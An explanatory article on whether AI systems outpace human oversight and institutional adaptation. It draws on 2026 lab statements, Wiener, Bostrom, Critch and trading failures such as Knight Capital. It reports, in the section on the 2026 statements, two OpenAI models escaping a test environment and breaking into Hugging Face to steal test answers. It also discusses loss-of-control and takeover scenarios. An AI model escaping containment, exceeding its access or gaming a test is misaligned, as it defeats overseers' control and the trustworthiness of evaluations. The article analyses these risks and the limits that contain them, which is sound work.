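# AI progress outpacing human oversight and institutional adaptation

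## What the claim that AI is outpacing us says

People who say that artificial intelligence is outpacing human oversight mean that AI systems act, produce work or improve faster than people can notice what the systems are doing, judge it, and change the rules that apply. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued a version of this in 1960, and in 2026 it became the public position of many of the people who build the most advanced systems. This claim about speed differs from the more familiar worry that machines will become more intelligent than people, although the same documents often contain both.

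Most of the recent argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that companies build on them. An AI agent uses tools and takes a series of actions on its own to carry out a task, while a plain chatbot only returns an answer. A typical example is Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic. The explainer *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how it writes code, checks it in a terminal and merges it into the shared codebase, sometimes with a person reviewing each step and sometimes with almost no review.

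### The statements of 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier: signatories and comments*, copied the list that day and counted 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) gave a count of 1,324 by 2 August. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts the signatories at only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But the list includes many senior people, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman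 said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Once AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. The signatories see a real risk that capability "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that no company or country can easily slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone stands to lose.

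The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not specify the tools or what evidence should prompt their use. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

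Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote when signing that the current pace is not yet dangerous, while David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Both comments appear in akrolsmir's copy. The list is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies think the option is worth having, but weaker evidence that AI has already outpaced anyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the text was too soft for the same reason. He wanted it to mention an option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares on the substance but answered that many people would not have signed a text that used the word "stop".

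The response was partly due to timing. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Seven weeks before the statement, Amodei had put the complaint in a more literary form. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking, talking tree of *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Two Hobbits try to rouse him to defend his forest while an army is cutting it down. In the several years that Congress can take to act, Amodei argues, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He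 welcomes the first moves by policymakers but worries that they are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. His remedy at that point was testing on the model of aviation: independent examiners would assess the largest models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block a release that failed. (In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and its sequel, *Part 2* (2026), he went on to call for slowing the technology itself.)

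Amodei grants that governments are often slow for good reasons, since their powers are grave. He also thinks that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have aimed at the wrong things, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He learned this from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, items that hardly matter can easily end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. If he is right, part of the delay has been useful because it gave lawmakers time to learn what the risks are.

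Amodei is also an interested party. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. His interest is a reason to check his factual premises carefully, but it does not show that any of them is false.

In September, the lawmakers behind what they describe as the three strongest state AI safety laws in the country took up the call. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only mechanism able to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei's target was Congress, whereas these state lawmakers had passed laws, but they still looked to the companies for the part they considered urgent.

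### Three comparisons in one

The phrase "faster than we can control" does not specify what is going faster or who "we" are. It covers three comparisons, each between a different machine process and a different human one. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that safety teams have to sprint every few months to head off new risks. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote about whole societies and states. An engineer reading an agent's code has a different problem from the ones they describe.

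One version of the claim compares how fast a system makes decisions with how fast people can notice an action, judge it and intervene effectively. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear old messages out of an inbox, and it deletes three hundred in a minute. By the time the owner opens the folder and sees that the first deletion was a mistake, the last message is gone too. A single agent is enough to cause this problem, and a second person watching the same screen would be little help.

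Another version of the claim compares how much AI systems do with review capacity, which is the number of actions or outputs that the available people can properly check in a given time. Suppose a small software firm has one reviewer who can read ten changes a day carefully, and its agents submit forty. None of the changes is urgent, but thirty go unread every day, and after a five-day week the backlog is 150. A second reviewer would help a good deal in this case.

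By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Anthropic figures reported by Fortune (2026). These figures cover only code output, and whether anyone is being outpaced also depends on how much review capacity grew over the same period.

Amodei also makes an argument about volume, but the harm he describes is delay. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He argues that if AI multiplies the number of candidates, it will jam the system, and patients will wait for treatments that work. An overloaded reviewer can therefore hold up good work when approval is required, or miss bad work when it can go ahead without approval.

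The remaining comparison sets the growth of AI capability against institutional adaptation, that is, the changes that laws, agencies, firms and professions make in response to a technology. A school notices in the autumn that pupils are using chatbots to draft essays, and it writes a rule about drafting. The rule comes into force the following autumn. By then some pupils have agents that find the sources, write the coursework and upload it, and the rule deals with last year's tool. Treebeard belongs here, and so does what legal scholars call the pacing problem. So does the passage in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 report behind the code figures, which warns that self-improving AI could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". As Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) reports, the company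 wanted an option to slow development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. (Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.)

A remedy for one of these may not help the others. If the companies released new models half as often, the school would have more time to write a better rule, but the inbox's owner would be no better off, because the agent that deleted the messages already exists.

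### Levels, rates and lags

A system's level is how capable it is at a given moment, while a rate is how much happens or changes per unit of time. The ability to draft a sound contract is part of a model's level. The number of contracts it drafts in an hour is a rate, and so is the amount by which the best model improves in a year. Strictly speaking, outpacing is a relation between two rates, in which one process runs faster than the process that should check it or adapt to it. Human oversight is the checking process in the first two comparisons, and it covers everything from noticing what a system does to stopping or correcting it.

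The useful quantity for the third comparison is the response lag, the time from a change in AI capability until a rule or practice that deals with it is in force. The lag continues past the first hearing, and if a bill is signed but takes effect two years later, the lag includes those two years.

When people call AI progress exponential, they mean that some measure of it doubles in a fixed period, the doubling time. If the doubling time is d and the response lag is L, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the response arrives. With a hypothetical doubling time of six months and a lag of two years, it grows sixteenfold. Cutting the lag to one year reduces that to fourfold. The result is very sensitive to both numbers, and the statements of 2026 give neither. Amodei's essay has "exponential" in its title but gives no doubling time.

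"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Dawn Song of Meta wrote in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the pace of progress "is itself accelerating". Any exponential accelerates in one sense, because even with a constant doubling time, each year adds more than the year before. Fears about automated research depend on the stronger claim that the doubling time itself gets shorter.

Some of the signatories' comments are about the level of AI capability and hardly about the rate of progress. Michael Tontchev, also of Meta, compares facing a superintelligence to playing a game of chess that a person will lose. More time would not save the weaker player. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, first mentions a rate of progress that society might not be ready for, then turns to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. It is reasonable to hold both views, but they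 are separate claims and need separate evidence.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

The same two strands appear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in which Wiener (1960), then professor of mathematics at MIT, set out the problem. He argued against the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. The line that the journal *Science* printed under the title combines his two replies, one about strategies and the other about speed, in the phrase "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

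Wiener argues that people may eventually be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but only after the machine has finished its task. This can happen "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". Machines are therefore open to human criticism in theory, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" unless our understanding of them keeps pace with what they do. Wiener gives the example of a car that hits a wall before the driver can react to what he sees.

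Later in the article, Wiener argues that people can fail to control a machine even when they have the power to intervene. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, people who cannot follow a machine's data at the machine's pace may not know *when* to turn it off until it is too late. Wiener's other example doesn't involve a clever machine. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the inventory of unsalable bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. That delay would ruin him whether the factory ran quickly or slowly.

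Wiener's argument about surpassing the designer starts from his thesis that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was a draughts (checkers) program that learned from the record of its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. He thought such programs were already no longer completely under their makers' control. His section on slavery is part of the same argument. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener holds that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This claim is about the slave's level of intelligence, and it would hold even if master and slave thought at the same speed.

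Writers on AI safety often quote Wiener's warning that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire. The full sentence is about machines with which we cannot efficiently interfere, because their action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to step in before it is complete. On this account, speed makes a mistake in the goal much more harmful, because an owner with time to watch the machine and correct it could recover from stating the purpose badly at first.

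Wiener covers the first of the three comparisons thoroughly. His example of the heap of bottles touches on the second, but it concerns information that arrives too late rather than a shortage of inspectors. He says little about the third. He remarks that the techniques of push-button war would change so much that experience of them would be out of date before anyone had gathered enough to program a machine, and he ends by doubting the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead with new powers is always for the best. He does not discuss legislatures and regulators, the institutions that fall behind in Amodei's essay.

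## How outpacing in rate differs from superiority in intelligence

Wiener warned that slow human action could nullify control, but he did not specify how slow, or compared with what. Today's debate conflates three comparisons, each of which allows a fairly exact answer in the form of an inequality.

### Three inequalities

Let E be the time between an AI system's act and the moment when its effect becomes irreversible. People need some time N to notice the act, J to judge it and I to intervene, and the sum of these is their reaction time. They are too slow if

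E < N + J + I

Suppose an AI agent sends a payment that the bank can recall for an hour. An accountant who checks the account every thirty minutes, needs ten minutes to decide and five to ring the bank will always catch a wrong payment in time, because the whole process takes at most 45 minutes. If she checks only once a day, she will usually be too late, even though she decides just as quickly and the agent is no faster.

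The comparison of volumes needs two rates. Let A be the number of outputs that arrive per day and C the review capacity. If H is the total reviewing time available per day and m is the time that one proper check takes, then C = H/m, and the reviewers fall behind if

A > C

The backlog then grows by A − C every day.

For institutions, what counts is whether a rule can tolerate the growth in capability during the response lag, which is the factor 2^(L/d) from the previous section. If the rule still works after capability has grown by a factor k, it comes too late if

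2^(L/d) > k

If capability doubles every six months, a rule drafted broadly enough to handle four times as much capability as a narrower one will last a year longer, so drafting a rule well can help as much as passing it quickly.

None of these inequalities includes a term for intelligence. The condition for institutions includes a measure of capability, but only the change in capability matters, and its level may be far below a human's. A law on toy drones would fall behind in the same way if the drones' range doubled every six months.

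### Growing faster and being ahead

Suppose one quantity starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, while another starts at 10 and doubles every year. After three years they are at 103 and 80. The second outpaces the first from the start, initially growing at about 7 a year, but becomes larger only after about 3.4 years. If it had started at 1, it would have taken half a year to become the faster-growing quantity and 6.7 years to become the larger one.

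After two years, the slow quantity still leads by 102 to 40, but the fast one will overtake it in less than a year and a half if it keeps doubling. Someone who compares only the levels could miss this, and someone who compares only the growth could declare the race lost while the slow quantity is still ten times as large. If the doubling stops after three years, the fast quantity stays at 80 and never gets ahead. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that growth in finite systems typically meets frictions and bends into an S-shaped curve. They write that it is unknown where those frictions would set in for automated AI research.

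A system can also be better than people at a task without outpacing them. A chess program that nobody has updated for ten years is not improving, but it still beats its owner.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which machines of constant intelligence design faster processors. He takes the idea of a speed explosion from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Chalmers holds that either explosion could happen without the other, and he assumes that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

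Chalmers then combines the two, supposing that each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, or just under four years, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale. Chalmers grants that physical limits would eventually end the process. But in this example, people would lose the ability to follow events in real time long before the gain in intelligence became dramatic.

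### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The best-known classification of these advantages is in chapter 3 of philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on limiting what machines can do, quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

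A speed superintelligence has human-level ability but does everything faster, whereas a quality superintelligence has a higher level of ability and must also meet a minimum speed. The 2018 paper therefore warns that limiting a machine's hardware to human speed would not be enough to make it safe, since the machine could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

The collective form is harder to classify. Adding members to a group usually raises its rate of work, but Bostrom's definition requires a level of performance far beyond any existing organisation's. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, compares baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. Someone who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel will find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do well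 at tasks that divide into parts, but communication adds overhead.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. In the discussion under the reading guide, the commenter PhilGoetz reports that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. PhilGoetz blames the way science is organised. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figures are weak evidence because they come from an analysis that PhilGoetz had not put online, but both sides accept that output has grown far more slowly than the number of scientists. On this evidence, having more members mainly affects how fast a group works, and it raises the group's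 level of intelligence only if the group is well organised.

Bostrom adds that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do immediately, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A mind whose only advantage is speed might use the extra time to design a better mind.

None of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence corresponds to the inequality about institutions, because they describe what a system can do at a given moment. Bostrom covers the speed of improvement in his next chapter, which, according to *Superintelligence 6*, is about how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent.

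More recent definitions still mix the two kinds of claim. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, which is a condition about level. They add that the system would do the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A system that beat the experts but took ten years would meet the main condition but not the additional one.

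### Four cases

A program that sells a share whenever the price drops below a set figure can act within microseconds. Its owner understands it completely, but nobody can step in before the sale is final. Failures in automated trading show how much money this can lose. The program is not a speed superintelligence, because it can do nothing else that a human intellect can. A system can therefore outpace people without being superintelligent in any of Bostrom's senses.

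An adviser far more intelligent than any person might answer only one question a year. If a government had twelve months to study each answer before acting, neither reaction time nor review capacity would be a problem. But the government may come to follow advice it cannot judge, and if the adviser has aims of its own, a year of study may not reveal them. Wiener described such a relationship when he wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. Taken literally, Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence excludes this adviser, because the definition requires a system to be at least as fast as a human. People could therefore lose control to a system that does not outpace them and does not fit any of his three forms of superintelligence.

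If a thousand clerks each handle twenty files a day, they produce 20,000 files, and an inspector who can check 200 a day would need 99 colleagues to keep up. No clerk is quick or clever, and the inspector could easily stop any one of them, but most of the mistakes go through because nobody opens the file. With human clerks, the office would have some warning, because hiring and training a thousand people takes time. But operators can copy an AI system complete with its memory, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so a firm with enough computers could go from one AI clerk to a thousand in an afternoon and still have only one inspector. Solomonoff also considered this possibility, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

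People usually picture a system that is both fast and brilliant. Rate and level are hardest to tell apart in this case, because an observer who cannot follow the system does not know whether he lacks the time or the ability. Hutter describes a scenario that could serve as a test, in which outsiders record what a much faster society does and play the recording in slow motion. If they can then understand it, speed was the only obstacle. The test gives a clear result for the share-selling program, whose owner would understand every frame. It does not help with the yearly adviser, which is already slow. Hutter expects outsiders to follow such a recording only if humans are already close to the upper limit of intelligence, which he finds unlikely. The outsiders would also fall steadily behind, since at a hundredfold slowdown one day's events take a hundred days to watch.

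### Critch's slow-motion video

Andrew Critch, who has spent years explaining the risks of AI to people inside and outside universities, noticed that they tended to ask for one story of how things go wrong, think of a way to prevent it, and stop worrying. In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, Critch recommends starting instead with a slow-motion film, taken as a train comes to a halt, in which the people look almost like figures in a photograph. Critch asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people, so that a single second would last them almost four months. The "human" objects around them would be nearly motionless, like plants or rocks, and the systems could take them apart for fuel or carbon.

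Critch tried the argument on about thirty people and showed half of them the video. Those who saw it spent much more time thinking of their own ways for things to go wrong. This informal trial is evidence that the picture persuades people, but not that it is accurate.

The figure of 10 million is doubtful. One of Critch's readers traced it to dividing a processor's speed, around a billion cycles per second, by the rate at which a brain cell can fire, around a hundred times per second. But a thought takes many steps in either medium, which is why another online post is titled *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A commenter on that post estimated that purpose-built hardware using 2024 chip technology could peak at about a million times human speed, at great expense. For most purposes the exact number hardly matters. Another of Critch's readers considered a hundredfold advantage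 plausible and thought the argument mostly held at that speed. If people need ten minutes to notice, judge and intervene, a mind a hundred times as fast has the equivalent of nearly seventeen hours to keep acting.

A more serious objection is that thinking faster does not make the physical world move faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of velocity, so a drone that moved a hundred times as fast would need at least ten thousand times the energy. A machine that has to persuade people must also wait for them to listen and decide. Some readers answered that such a machine could talk to thousands of people at once, or find ways to do without them. Those are good answers, but they rely on volume or ability rather than speed. The objection is strongest for physical actions and weakest for actions inside computers, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, where little has to move.

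Bostrom had described a gentler version of the same scene, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup falls towards the carpet for several hours, long enough for the fast mind to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would be an hour and a quarter at that speed rather than several hours.) The fast mind looks after the friend in Bostrom's scene but may take the friend apart in Critch's. Both minds have an enormous advantage in speed, so the difference lies in what they want and what they are able to do.

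Speed alone implies only that people cannot respond in time. Hostility and the power to build what Critch calls a human-disassembler are further assumptions. The picture also implicitly assumes a higher level of ability, since a civilisation with 10 million years to think would presumably learn a good deal. Critch acknowledges in the comments that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for disaster, though "a big deal in a lot of scenarios".

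### From outpacing to loss of control

People often argue that AI systems outpace human oversight and that people will therefore lose control of them. As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. A version that works needs four more premises:

1. AI systems outpace human oversight.
2. The acts that escape oversight matter.
3. People cannot undo those acts afterwards.
4. Nothing limited beforehand what the systems could do.
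5. People cannot slow or stop the process.
6. Therefore people lose control of something that matters.

People can control a process before, during or after its actions. Premise 1 rules out only one way of doing this, judging each act as it comes, and the added premises rule out the other ways.

The condition that the acts matter is easy to forget because the examples people choose so often meet it. A spelling corrector changes thousands of words that nobody reviews, and few people would call that a loss of control. Small acts can add up, however, as in Wiener's bottle factory, where each bottle is harmless but the heap of them ruins the owner.

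The inequality for reaction time already includes irreversibility, so the premise matters mainly for the arguments from volume and from slow institutions. Irreversibility is also largely a design choice. If a mail provider keeps deleted messages for thirty days, E rises from zero to thirty days, and the owner of the inbox has plenty of time to correct mistakes at her old pace. But undoing mistakes also takes work. If each wrong deletion takes ten minutes to find and restore, and an agent makes more than six an hour, one person working without a break will fall behind on repairs, even though every error is reversible in principle.

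People live comfortably with machines they cannot keep up with, usually because they set limits beforehand. A household fuse, designed years earlier, cuts the current before anyone notices a fault. Organisations do the same with people. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from Target, the American chain store. The company as a whole is slow, but an employee can react at once because the company worked out the procedures and incentives over months or years. Letting an AI agent read a mailbox but not delete anything is the same kind of control. Such limits can fail, as when OpenAI's closed test environment did not contain the two models that broke into Hugging Face.

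Slowing the process is technically possible, contrary to the premise that nobody can do it. Genewein and colleagues note that a digital mind, unlike a brain, can be run faster or slower, or paused for any length of time. The people in charge may not choose to slow it, however. In 2012, Hutter thought that resisting technology or market forces was politically very difficult though not impossible, and compared it to the slow-moving discussions on climate change. Competition, which worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, makes it hard to slow the whole industry, but a firm can still pause one of its own agents.

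The answer can therefore differ between kinds of act, even for the same system. An agent may work under tight limits when it handles money and under none when it writes code. For a single agent, most of the dispute should be about limits and reversibility. For institutions, the premise about slowing down matters most, since lawmakers can hardly set limits in advance on capabilities that nobody has foreseen. Even if all five premises hold, it follows only that people have lost control. Concluding that they come to harm requires a further premise, that the system does things people would have wanted to stop.

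### How intelligence changes the rates

Intelligence does not appear in the inequalities, but it affects several of their terms. The clearest case is m, the time that one proper check takes. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for reviewing and each output takes fifteen minutes to check, so it can check 160 a week. If 100 outputs arrive each week, the team keeps up easily. Then a more capable model replaces the old one and also produces 100 outputs a week, but they are harder to follow and take two hours each to check. The team can now check only 20 a week, so the backlog grows by 80 a week even though the new model works no faster. Greater capability also lengthens J, the time needed to judge an act, and the part of the response lag that lawmakers spend finding out what they are dealing with.

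Greater speed can also make a system more capable. Many search and planning programs give better answers with more computing time, so a faster chess program plays better under the same time limit. A mind that runs a hundred times as fast can consider a reply from several angles and look up the facts before the other person notices a pause. Hutter concludes that there is no easy way to separate speed sharply from intelligence. The distinction is clearest when a machine does exactly what it did before in less time, and less clear when it uses the saved time to think further.

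Better outputs do not always take longer to check. Genewein and colleagues mention the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. For those, a very hard theorem needs little more human checking than an easy one, though someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Most work, such as a plan for reforming a health service, has no equivalent of Lean.

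Some outputs can't be checked at any speed, for either of two reasons. The first is that the reviewers may lack the ability. More time may not solve this, even though a person with unlimited paper could in principle carry out any computation by hand. That person could copy out each step correctly without understanding what the steps achieve, and the copying could take many lifetimes. Wiener also allowed for such a delay, since he thought people might eventually understand, but that it could take any number of years or generations. The second reason is that the evidence may not exist yet. If the yearly adviser recommends a policy whose benefits should appear in thirty years, no reviewer, human or AI, can observe the result today.

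If people cannot check a system's answers, m in the volume inequality is infinite and review capacity is zero, so even one output a year exceeds that capacity. Slowing the system down helps only if people use the time to find a better way of checking, or decide not to act on answers they cannot check.

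## Decision speed and human reaction time

The inequality for reaction time shows whether people are too late to prevent a single act. But many failures consist of one mistake that a system repeats until somebody stops it, and then the damage depends on how long the repetition lasts:

harm before a stop = actions per second × reaction time × harm per action

Reaction time is N + J + I, as before, in seconds. Harm per action is the harm that remains after people have undone what they can. The formula multiplies its three terms, so halving any one of them halves the damage. An operator whose staff cannot react faster could instead run the system at half speed or let it spend half as much per transaction.

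### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to a routine update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent out orders, but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order accidentally switched it on. The old program split a customer's order into small pieces and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count, and nobody had tested the program since, so it kept sending orders.

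Knight's trading system produced over 4 million executions, or completed trades, from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, which is roughly 1,480 a second. Knight lost $460 million, or about $115 per execution and $10.2 million a minute. At that average rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This is a rough estimate, because neither the rate of trading nor the loss per trade was constant.

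From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's own system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old program, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw an unusual volume of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these shares came from. When the technicians intervened, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began to run the old program as well.

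The staff could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router from the market. But Knight had no procedure for when to do that, and they looked for the fault while the system kept trading. Much of the delay therefore came from judging and intervening, and a faster alarm alone might not have helped much.

A limit that worked automatically would have saved far more. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, so its exposure had grown by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the program would have reached the limit within the first second. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under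 a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index dropped by 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen. That September, two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (which regulates futures), published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They blamed a large investor who wanted to sell $4.1 billion worth of E-Minis (75,000 futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index).

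The investor left the sale to a program. It offered contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "regardless of price or time", according to the summary of the finding in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed many contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold more.

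At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the exchange CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised, according to the passage of the official report that Drum (2010) quotes, and within three minutes the contract had gained more than 40 points. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single case cannot prove it.

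Nobody could have worked out what was wrong in five seconds. CME's review of the period involved more than 3 million system messages, and the regulators took almost five months to publish their findings. The five-second pause gave buyers, human or automated, time to return, and it did not depend on anyone diagnosing the problem. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the selling program continued until 2:51, by then selling into a rising market.

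Nanex, a company that analyses market data, disputed the official account of the cause. It argued that the program mostly sold after prices had reached the bottom, and that it had been supplying contracts to willing buyers throughout. Nanex gave more weight to overloaded and delayed price feeds. On either account, the program that sold E-Minis was simple and followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Knight's program was also simple, consisting of old code that no longer had its counter.

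### Market events too fast to notice

The flash crash lasted minutes, but some crashes are much shorter. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (preprint 2012, journal version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing, by more than 0.8% in total and in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps, an average of more than ten per trading day across the market.

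Johnson and colleagues compared the duration of market crashes and upward price spikes with two measures of human speed. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice something and react physically. Crashes and spikes that lasted more than a second followed a power law, in which larger price moves become rarer in a fixed proportion. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They concluded that people can't take part at these speeds and only machines compete. In their theory, fast programs have to be simple, so many of them end up with the same strategy and trade in the same direction at once.

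The evidence for this last step is indirect. Johnson and colleagues had price data but did not know who was trading, and they acknowledged that they might need to identify the traders to decide between explanations.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offered a different explanation. They examined 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months and found that 68% began with an intermarket sweep order, which lets a trader buy or sell very quickly on one exchange without first searching the others for a better price. A large order can use up all the offers near the current price on that exchange, even when better ones are available elsewhere. Golub and colleagues therefore blamed the division of trading among many exchanges and market regulation that protected only the best price on each exchange. Johnson and colleagues had argued that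 no rule about crashes could be the cause, because upward spikes were just as common. But a sweep order can push a price in either direction, so their argument does not rule out this explanation.

More recent data also give less reason to single out trading programs as the cause. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports that the number of these events in 100 heavily traded shares rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021. However, a third of the 2021 events occurred on one day in January, during a rush of buying in which American Airlines shares alone accounted for 444. Most events occurred just after the main trading session opened or closed, when there are few orders in the market. Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause is a momentary shortage of orders, and that it hardly matters whether people or programs withdrew them.

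The disputed cause matters for the remedy, since regulators could change the rules for one type of order much more easily than the whole mix of trading strategies, but it doesn't affect whether a person could react in time. The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average, so a supervisor as quick as a chess grandmaster would typically have noticed a problem about a quarter of a second after the event ended.

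### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

Forms of human control differ greatly in how well they work when decisions are fast. People can approve each action before it happens, supervise a system that they can stop, or set limits in advance that a machine enforces.

Requiring a person to approve each action prevents harm during the reaction time, but it limits the system to that person's speed. At one second per decision, one person would have needed 46 days without sleep to approve Knight's 4 million executions.

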